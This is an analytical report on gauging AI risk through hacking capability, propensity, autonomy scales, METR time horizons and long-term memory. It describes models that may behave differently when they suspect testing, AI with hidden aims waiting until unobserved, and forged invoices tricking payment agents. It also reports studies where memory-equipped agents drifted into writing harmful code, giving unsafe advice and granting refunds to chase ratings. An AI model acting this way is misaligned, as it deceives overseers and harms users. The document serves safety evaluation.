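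METR's work measures this hazard far more directly than an AGI score could. A smaller company with the same model but fewer chips and researchers might get much less acceleration from it, yet a score for the model alone would be the same at both companies. METR's method is expensive, though, and depends on the company's cooperation. Tests of the model might replace it, but they have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

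### Less hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to hold back one dangerous ability while improving the rest. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, because it planned to publish the weights and couldn't recall them afterwards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

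| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The model seems to have kept its overall lead despite the cuts. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on a general capability index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best open-weight model on that index was therefore worse at this kind of hacking than at least one model below it. A regulator who looked only at the index would have ranked the two in the wrong order for this ability.

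The difference is modest, though. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have solved 57.2 percentage points more of the tasks than K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest came with the model's general improvement, which is roughly what we would expect if risk depends on overall capability. K3.1 Pro also scored 65.7% on a coding benchmark, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, and finding software flaws requires many of the same skills as fixing them. Now that the weights are public, others could also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

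### What a model tends to do

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, at finding software flaws but behaved unsafely far less often. A capability score alone would make the newer model look more dangerous, because it would reflect the improved skill but not the change in propensity, which is what a system tends to do.

A more capable model can cause fewer security breaches if it attempts them less often. Suppose one model tries to get around a security restriction in one task out of 100 and succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, while a more capable model tries in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds in half. The first breaks through once in 1,000 tasks and the second once in 2,000, so the more capable model causes half as many breaches. It might still be more dangerous if its breaches did more than twice as much damage.

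Propensity matters differently when a person intends the harm, because the model then needs only to be willing to help, and the developer can also block requests or close accounts. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, whereas losing control of a model depends more on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.

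Anthropic's policy reflects this in its threshold for misaligned AI. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer may argue that a model is safe largely because its abilities are limited. As those abilities grow, that argument becomes harder to make, and the developer will probably need other evidence, including evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage its users.

Good behaviour is also harder to establish than ability. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. It may also recognise that it is being tested, and Mythos 5.2 said it suspected this more often than other recent Claude models did. Its good results are encouraging evidence of how it behaves in tests, but weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

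### Hazards that nobody has listed

One objection to a list of hazards is that it contains only what its writers thought of. Existing lists differ even about well-known dangers, so they have probably all missed others. Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for cyberwarfare but none for mass manipulation. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks, and DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework only in September 2025, more than a year after the first version.

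A general measure doesn't need such a list, but testers can't use it to decide where to look. They can deal with part of the problem by having people from many fields try a new model and look for harmful uses without a checklist.

Faster AI research would make the gaps in the lists more dangerous. Anthropic warns that such acceleration could lead to "all of the threats listed above (and more)" developing very quickly. Testers would then have less time to notice a new hazard before models could cause it. Companies therefore have a reason to measure research acceleration even if their current models pass every test for weapons and sabotage.

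## Autonomy as a separate dimension

A company can make a model more dangerous by giving it more access, even if its capability score stays the same. Several researchers therefore grade autonomy separately, but they use the word to mean either how much people let a system do alone or how much it is able to do alone, and these can differ widely for the same system.

### From no AI to AI as an agent

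Morris and colleagues use "autonomy" mainly in the first sense. To their levels of performance they add six levels of autonomy, which are based on how a person and a system share the work. For each level of autonomy, they name the capability that would probably make it succeed and some risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Likely to work with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
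| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | No AI | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Search engine, grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents, generating code, recommending entertainment | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
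| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and divide tasks as equals | Training against a chess program, AI companions | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants that act alone (not yet achieved) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

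Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" these arrangements but doesn't determine which one people choose. A school might ban AI from an exam however good it gets, and a learner driver would still need a car without automation. They expect general systems to unlock some levels of autonomy early because the systems' abilities are uneven. For instance, an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at summarising, which would make it a useful consultant for that task.

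The fourth column gives an estimate of when an arrangement will work well, but people can try it sooner. A careless developer can give a weak model full control of an email account, and the result may be dangerous because the model isn't ready. The table also shows that harm doesn't require much autonomy, since a recommender system at Level 2 may help to radicalise people.

Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI (Level 5) will act as people intend without constant oversight and know when to consult them, yet they list misalignment as a risk of that level. A regulator would most want to identify a system that ran alone and pursued the wrong aims, but by their description such a system arguably wouldn't qualify as Level 5. It would be simpler to grade how much freedom a system has and test its behaviour separately.

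### One model in two jobs

Suppose a company uses a model to prepare 200 supplier payments a day, and the model gets one in 200 wrong. The company can use the model as an adviser, with an accountant approving each payment, or as an agent that makes the payments itself.

| Arrangement | Payments a day | Wrong payments in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser; the accountant catches nine errors in ten | 200 | 1 |
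| Adviser; the accountant barely looks and catches one in ten | 200 | 9 |
| Agent, with no check | 200 | 10 |
| Agent, with no check and more work | 2,000 | 100 |

The model has the same capability grade in every row, but the number of wrong payments varies a hundredfold. Much of the difference comes from whether the accountant checks the payments, and approving them unread is almost as risky as having no approval step. The arrangement matters even more if someone tricks the model with forged invoices or if the model has acquired aims of its own, because an agent can use the bank login to make bad payments directly, whereas an adviser would have to get each one past the accountant.

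### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To illustrate this, its example uses the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy, and the user always makes the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

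| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it, but can't take over |
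| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data, and asks only for passwords, other missing access or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its log or switch it off |

The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, Agent, describes an AI that consults people when it should, whereas the observer at the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale cannot advise the agent even if it needs advice. "Level 5 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one for controlling undersea machines, and adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for deciding how strictly a company should govern the agents it builds.

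Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act on an intention and depends on an agent's tools. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has high autonomy but can do little else. Another agent might have a browser, a code editor and access to files, but have low autonomy because it stops for feedback at every step.

They use the distinction to criticise company safety frameworks that ask whether an AI can complete a dangerous task alone. For example, a framework might rate an agent that earns money by itself as less safe than one that fails to do so only because it waits for approval. But the risks are similar if the second agent's user can let it continue with one click, because an approval step provides protection only when the user might refuse.

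"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue them after testing, and developers would have to renew them after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting. Testers would first run the agent without any help. If it missed a set pass mark, a user would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The least help it needed to pass would determine its level.

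This test is practical, but it partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent may need help because its developer made it wait for permission or because it can't do the job, and the test could assign the same level in either case. A weak agent would then look reassuringly low in autonomy even if its developer never required it to ask permission. A certificate should record separately what help the agent needs and what it may do without asking.

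### Autonomy with generality and intelligence

In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed profiling AI agents by their autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy (how far they can affect their surroundings). A self-driving taxi, for example, acts alone and controls a heavy vehicle, but does only one kind of job. A chatbot that can discuss anything may be unable to change anything outside the conversation. The profile grades efficacy separately, while the scales based on a person's role leave it out. But *Defining AI Agents* classes the profile's autonomy levels as based on task performance, so they too may mix what an agent can do alone with what people let it do.

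Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, redefines AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" in *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that power and risk are greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. At the time, he thought only humans combined all three.

A Go program can be brilliant and choose every move itself, but it lacks generality because it can only play Go. A brilliant general adviser lacks autonomy because it needs someone to carry out its advice. A general agent that isn't very intelligent will probably make mistakes that people notice. A system that combines intelligence, generality and autonomy could pursue an aim in many fields without help and outwit those trying to stop it.

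This account explains well how people might lose control of AI, but it explains misuse less well. A criminal who asks a model for help with a weapon would carry out the plan, so the model needs only the right knowledge. Some narrow systems, such as a program that spreads between computers and deletes files, could also do great damage on their own. A regulator who watched only for systems with all three properties would miss both kinds.

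Aguirre also disagrees with Feng and colleagues about why AI systems had usually acted as assistants. He thinks companies kept them that way partly by choice, but largely because the systems weren't competent enough to trust with complicated actions. For example, if each step of a 20-step task succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 54% of the time. On this view, autonomy will tend to rise with reliability because companies will have more reason to allow it, though they can still choose not to.

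### Capable AI without agency

If the combination is what makes AI dangerous, developers could leave out autonomy. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design in 2025, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. The system would be designed to answer accurately and would have no goals to pursue in the world. Researchers could still use it to study diseases or AI safety.

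However, somebody could turn such a system into an agent with very little work. A short program could prompt it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Aguirre notes in his table of missing abilities that language models "can be made agents via wrappers", and he gives a 90% chance that known techniques of this sort will bring AI agency to human level.

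The objection is strong against a plan to publish the system and rely on its passivity, but weaker against the design itself. In the loop just described, a person supplies the goal, so the danger is mostly misuse, and a company that keeps the system on its own servers can watch for such loops. A model trained to pursue goals, by contrast, might have hidden ones. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's planned action would cause harm. That would be useful even if other companies kept building agents, provided the estimates were accurate and someone made sure the agents were bound by them.

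### The length of task a system can finish

Autonomy in the second sense, what a system can do alone, is easier to measure. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent should complete at a given success rate, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled professionals to do most of them, timing those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

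chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 10 hours and *b* is 0.6. The agent then has a 50% chance on a ten-hour task, about 30% on a 40-hour task and about 80% on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR says that an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can run for ten hours by itself, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, and isn't even on every task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third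 and had mixed results on the rest.

The human baseline is a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. Someone who works on it every day would often be much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

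Models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can readily use reinforcement learning to improve models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

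An agent working without a supervisor has to decide what to try next and whether its work is good enough. A week-long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that the same agent could be left alone for a week with an open-ended project.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

As models improve, testers need longer tasks, which are expensive to create and to time because each human attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week. Before the update, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take humans. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes a working week,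 the horizon later reported for Astra.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve and the mix of tasks. METR (2026) found in March that a few failures on very easy tasks could flatten its curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and increased their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, made little difference to most models' horizons but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%.

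In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's human times leave out failed attempts. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder than the successful times implied. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend looks much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

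Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress in ability.

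For an unsupervised agent, a 99% horizon would often be more useful than a 50% one, but METR doesn't publish it. Measuring it would take many more short tasks, nearly all of them free of design errors. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of such errors, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Data from real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tests do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. Morris and colleagues would probably call AI used this way a consultant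 or collaborator, even though the same models could attempt longer jobs alone.

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An average across these tasks would be a poor guide to how closely to supervise agents on any one of them.

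Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data and similar figures from Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. He reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

The gap is probably real but may be smaller than that. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a capability index, not a METR measurement, and comparing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's data gives a ratio of 33. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If more than one in five were, no agent could reach 80%. Still, a manager deciding how long to leave an agent alone with ordinary company work would do better to start from an estimate of minutes than from METR's headline figure of a week.

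### Whether planning and memory scores can stand in

The AGI score, which Hendrycks and colleagues based on CHC theory, has no component for autonomy. Tests of human intelligence have little reason to include one, since an examiner sets every task and tells the person when to stop. No ability score could measure autonomy in the sense of what people let a system do, since GPT-5 would get the same 57% whether it was answering homework questions or controlling a company's bank account.

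Planning and memory scores may be a poor guide to what a system can do alone, even though long jobs need both. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 already had that point when its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Astra can't score any higher on planning, but its horizon is a working week, which at 40 hours is about 17 times as long. That ratio is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories and Astra has no published result, so an improvement of that size could have happened without adding a point for either planning or memory storage.

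Burnell and colleagues' profile would capture more of a system's autonomy. It covers executive functions, such as setting goals and switching tasks, and metacognition, which includes catching one's own errors, as an agent must when nobody else is checking. Morris and colleagues likewise expect the higher autonomy levels to work well only if a system knows when to ask for help. A system could rank very high on all of these and still have no permission to act, so its developer would have to report separately what the system is permitted to do.

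## Long-term memory as a separate dimension

An agent can finish a week's worth of work and keep nothing it learned for the next job. Storing new memories is worth 10 of the 100 points in the AGI score, and it is the only one of the ten abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero. AI products now have memory features, so those zeros may be out of date. The ability may also matter more to safety than its 10 points suggest, because a system that keeps what it learns gradually becomes different from the one its developer tested.

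### What earns the ten points

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points among nine tasks.

| Group | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Names, faces, voices and facts | 2 | Meet several invented people, then say which one is the botanist |
| Associations | Preferences and corrections | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
| Associations | Procedures | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher learned earlier |
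| Meaning | Stories | 1 | Answer questions about the plot of a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaning | Films | 1 | Explain a character's motives |
| Meaning | Events | 1 | Say which of two subjects the user mentioned first |
| Exact content | Short texts | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick |
| Exact content | Sets | 1 | Name the items on a list of 10 to 20 words |
| Exact content | Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

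Most of the examples specify a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences", and a few specify a week's worth. That wording seems to let a tester feed a model two days of material in a few minutes. Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute for 32 waking hours takes in 288,000 words, or a little under 400,000 tokens. All of that text would fit in a million-token context window. The delay therefore matters less than the rules that the test must take place in a new session and that external tools such as internet search must be off.

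Khoja and Hiscott attribute the two zeros to the models being "frozen" after training and starting every session afresh. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

### Four kinds of memory

People use "memory" for at least four different things an AI system can have, and the two schemes based on human abilities treat them differently.

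| Kind | How long it lasts | Storage points in the AGI score | Memory in Burnell and colleagues' profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in training | Until the developer retrains the model | None; they count towards knowledge and retrieval | Yes, as knowledge of the world |
| Context window | Until the session ends | None; it counts towards working memory | Yes, for as long as the system keeps the information |
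| Stored notes that software searches later | Until someone deletes them | Depends on the grader | Yes, if they are part of the system |
| Lasting changes to the weights | Until later training overwrites them | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools, such as internet search, but it is unclear whether a product's own stored notes count as external tools. Their discussion favours counting them. They argue that searching private documents is only fetching facts from a database, whereas the long-term memory they suggest would adjust the model's weights. But a grader who sees only the answers can't tell whether the model recalled a phone number from a note or from its weights.

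Burnell and colleagues don't require a particular mechanism for memory, so built-in notes would normally count, but looking up a historical event on the web would not. Their rule that people must have the same tools as the system is hard to apply here. If the system has notes, the people in the baseline should perhaps have notebooks, and nearly everyone with a notebook can give a phone number two days later.

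They also treat learning and memory as two of their ten faculties. A system fails at learning if it never takes in a new fact, and at memory if it takes the fact in but later loses it. The blog post *Continual Learning* similarly distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them. A household robot with a perfect record of which plants it watered last week could earn several points for storage, but it might never work out that one of them needs less water and so overwater it every week.

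### Where memory stands in 2026

ChatGPT has been able to save details about its users between conversations since 2024. The coding and office agents Codex and Claude Cowork go further. According to the benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), both follow set procedures for storing memories and reusable skills, but can choose what to keep within those procedures. The benchmark places this near the bottom of a five-step scale. At the top, an agent would set its own research goals and revise them as its findings accumulated.

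These features don't change the model's weights. Changing the weights after release is harder, because training a model on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose a "sleep" phase to avoid this. The model first switches on spare parameters and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts of the network have learned. It then "dreams" by generating practice material about the new knowledge and training on it.

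In one experiment, they asked models questions about passages that the models could no longer see.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, best version | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The model could answer almost a third of the questions without training on the passages, so the best version added 17 points for one passage and about 14 for 200. Most of the gain came from dreaming. The method also helped models learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models that relied on the context window did much worse when they had to learn both, while the version with three rounds of consolidation did nearly as well as it had with each language alone.

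This is progress, and it weakens the claim in *Continual Learning* that storage shows no measurable trend to forecast from. But a system that still gets half the questions wrong would probably struggle with the AGI score's story task, which also puts two days' worth of other experience between the story and the questions. The method hasn't changed ordinary products much either. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static".

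*Continual Learning Exam* measures what agents can do with stored notes while their weights stay frozen. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in the same job, with later assignments building on earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.17%.

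The best system finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. In the other 92, it passed an average of about 1.6 assignments before getting stuck. That is a poor result for an agent that is supposed to improve with experience, but it may have failed either because it forgot something or because the work was too hard. Rerunning the agent with its notes erased after every assignment would help separate these causes.

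### Whether a zero would still be fair

Zero is still the right score for a model with frozen weights and no notes, and would be right for most models released since GPT-5, but it is now too low for many products. A system that keeps decent notes should be able to recall preferences, procedures, stories, events, short texts and word lists, at least when they arrive as text. Those tasks are worth six points. Most of the other four points are for remembering faces, voices, films and designs, which are harder to record in writing.

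If GPT-5 gained six points and nothing else changed, its total would rise from 57% to 63%. The six-point gain is a guess based on the task descriptions, since nobody seems to have published a test of it. It would be best to publish two storage scores, one with the product's notes and one without.

### What a lasting memory could change

Safety tests before release rely on the deployed system behaving like the tested one. A frozen model with no saved notes roughly meets this condition because every session starts from the same state. A system that keeps what it learns can diverge from its tested behavior in several ways.

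A system with long-term memory might pursue an aim across sessions. A model that acquired an aim in training carries it in its weights into every session, even without lasting memory. Memory adds a record of progress, such as which files the system has already copied and which of its actions a reviewer questioned. Burnell and colleagues' profile includes prospective memory, the ability to carry out a planned action when a particular cue appears, such as buying milk when passing a shop. A system with bad aims could use this ability to wait until nobody was checking. The nearest task in the AGI score is following a stored preference without a reminder, which is worth one point.

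The behaviour of a system with long-term memory might drift through ordinary use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a stored fact. "Sometimes prefers morning meetings" might become "prefers morning meetings" and then "only accepts morning meetings", although no single summary looks badly wrong.

Planted or mistaken content could also persist in long-term memory. Suppose a forged email tricks a payments agent into accepting a new bank account for a supplier. An agent without long-term memory might send one payment to the thief. An agent that saves the account number and pays the supplier twice a week would send the thief 26 payments in three months unless somebody noticed.

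### Agents that refused less after gaining experience

The best measurements of drift come from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the strategies it found useful, then asked it to write harmful code.

| | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Before it had any memories | 99.4% | 0.6% |
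| With its saved strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With a reminder that memories are only for reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, and nobody had planted anything in its notes. A developer who tested it on release day would have seen an almost perfect refusal rate. The reminder recovered only 12.5 of the 45 points lost. It's less certain that memory itself caused the drop. Several pages of coding advice might make a model more willing to write any code, even if the advice came from a textbook rather than the model's own experience. A comparison with textbook advice of the same length would test this.

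In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models written records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records linked certain actions to good ratings. In one medical case, the records showed that reassurance pleased patients, so the model told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. The researchers wrote these 40 cases to expose the problem, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But the absence of unsafe responses without the records is strong evidence that the records caused the failures.

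The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth, when its behavior deteriorated sharply. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it inferred that refunds earn high ratings. A safety test lasting 50 conversations would have missed the decline. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers checked the agent with only ten questions at a time.

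Saved tools can carry mistakes forward, as saved notes can. Shao and colleagues had agents write a small program for one task and then gave them a similar task with a security trap, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, and in about half of those the saved program was flawed. An agent that wrote a new program each time might have made the same errors, so the result doesn't show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

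Other work from 2026 mostly adds warnings and tests. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers 36 types of risk, using memories that mix correct and misleading content. In one example, a user reports that caffeine relieved a headache and the agent stores this as a general lesson, which could be bad advice for the next person. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which behaviour changed substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats the number as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The evidence is weakest for the most alarming possibility, that an agent will pursue a hidden aim from one session to the next, because Shao and colleagues' experiments don't test for it.

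### Notes that people can read and weights that they can't

Lasting changes to a model's weights would most clearly earn points for storage, but they may be the hardest kind of memory to supervise. If an agent writes a note that refunds earn high ratings, its operator can find and delete it. Altered weights contain no such note, and restoring an earlier version would also erase everything useful the model had learned since.

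Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on material they had generated themselves, even when it contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. One computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. For another model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own material. These were mostly small open models. A large company would probably do more safety training, but it would have to repeat that training every time the model learned something.

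### Corrections that last

Lasting memory can also make systems safer. An agent that remembers a failed command can avoid repeating it, and one that remembers "never email a client without asking me" is safer than one that has to be told every day. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This shows that agents can use a correction right away, but not that they will still follow it a month later.

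A good memory also discards wrong or outdated information, which Burnell and colleagues count as part of the ability. The refund agent remembered its lesson but needed to recognise that the lesson was bad. The AGI score touches on this only in the task on preferences and corrections, where a system must replace a user's old weight or employer with the new one. A system could therefore earn nine of the ten storage points without being able to discard false information.

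### Harm within one session

Many serious harms don't require an AI system to have lasting memory. A person who wants help with a weapon can get it in a single conversation and write down the answers. A cyberattack can run from start to finish in one long session. Removing a system's lasting memory would do little to prevent either.

Memory matters most for harms that build up slowly and for how long a safety test stays valid. Its 10% weight in a measure of intelligence has little to do with either. The storage score can also be a poor warning of safety problems. The coding agent whose refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had frozen weights and a file of notes, so a strict grader would have given it zero for storage both before and after the drop.

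A regulator would learn more by asking whether a deployed system keeps information between sessions, and in what form. If it does, the developer could save copies of its memory after 10, 100 and 1,000 sessions and rerun the safety tests with each copy. Running the tests with the memory erased would show how much of any change in the results was due to memory.
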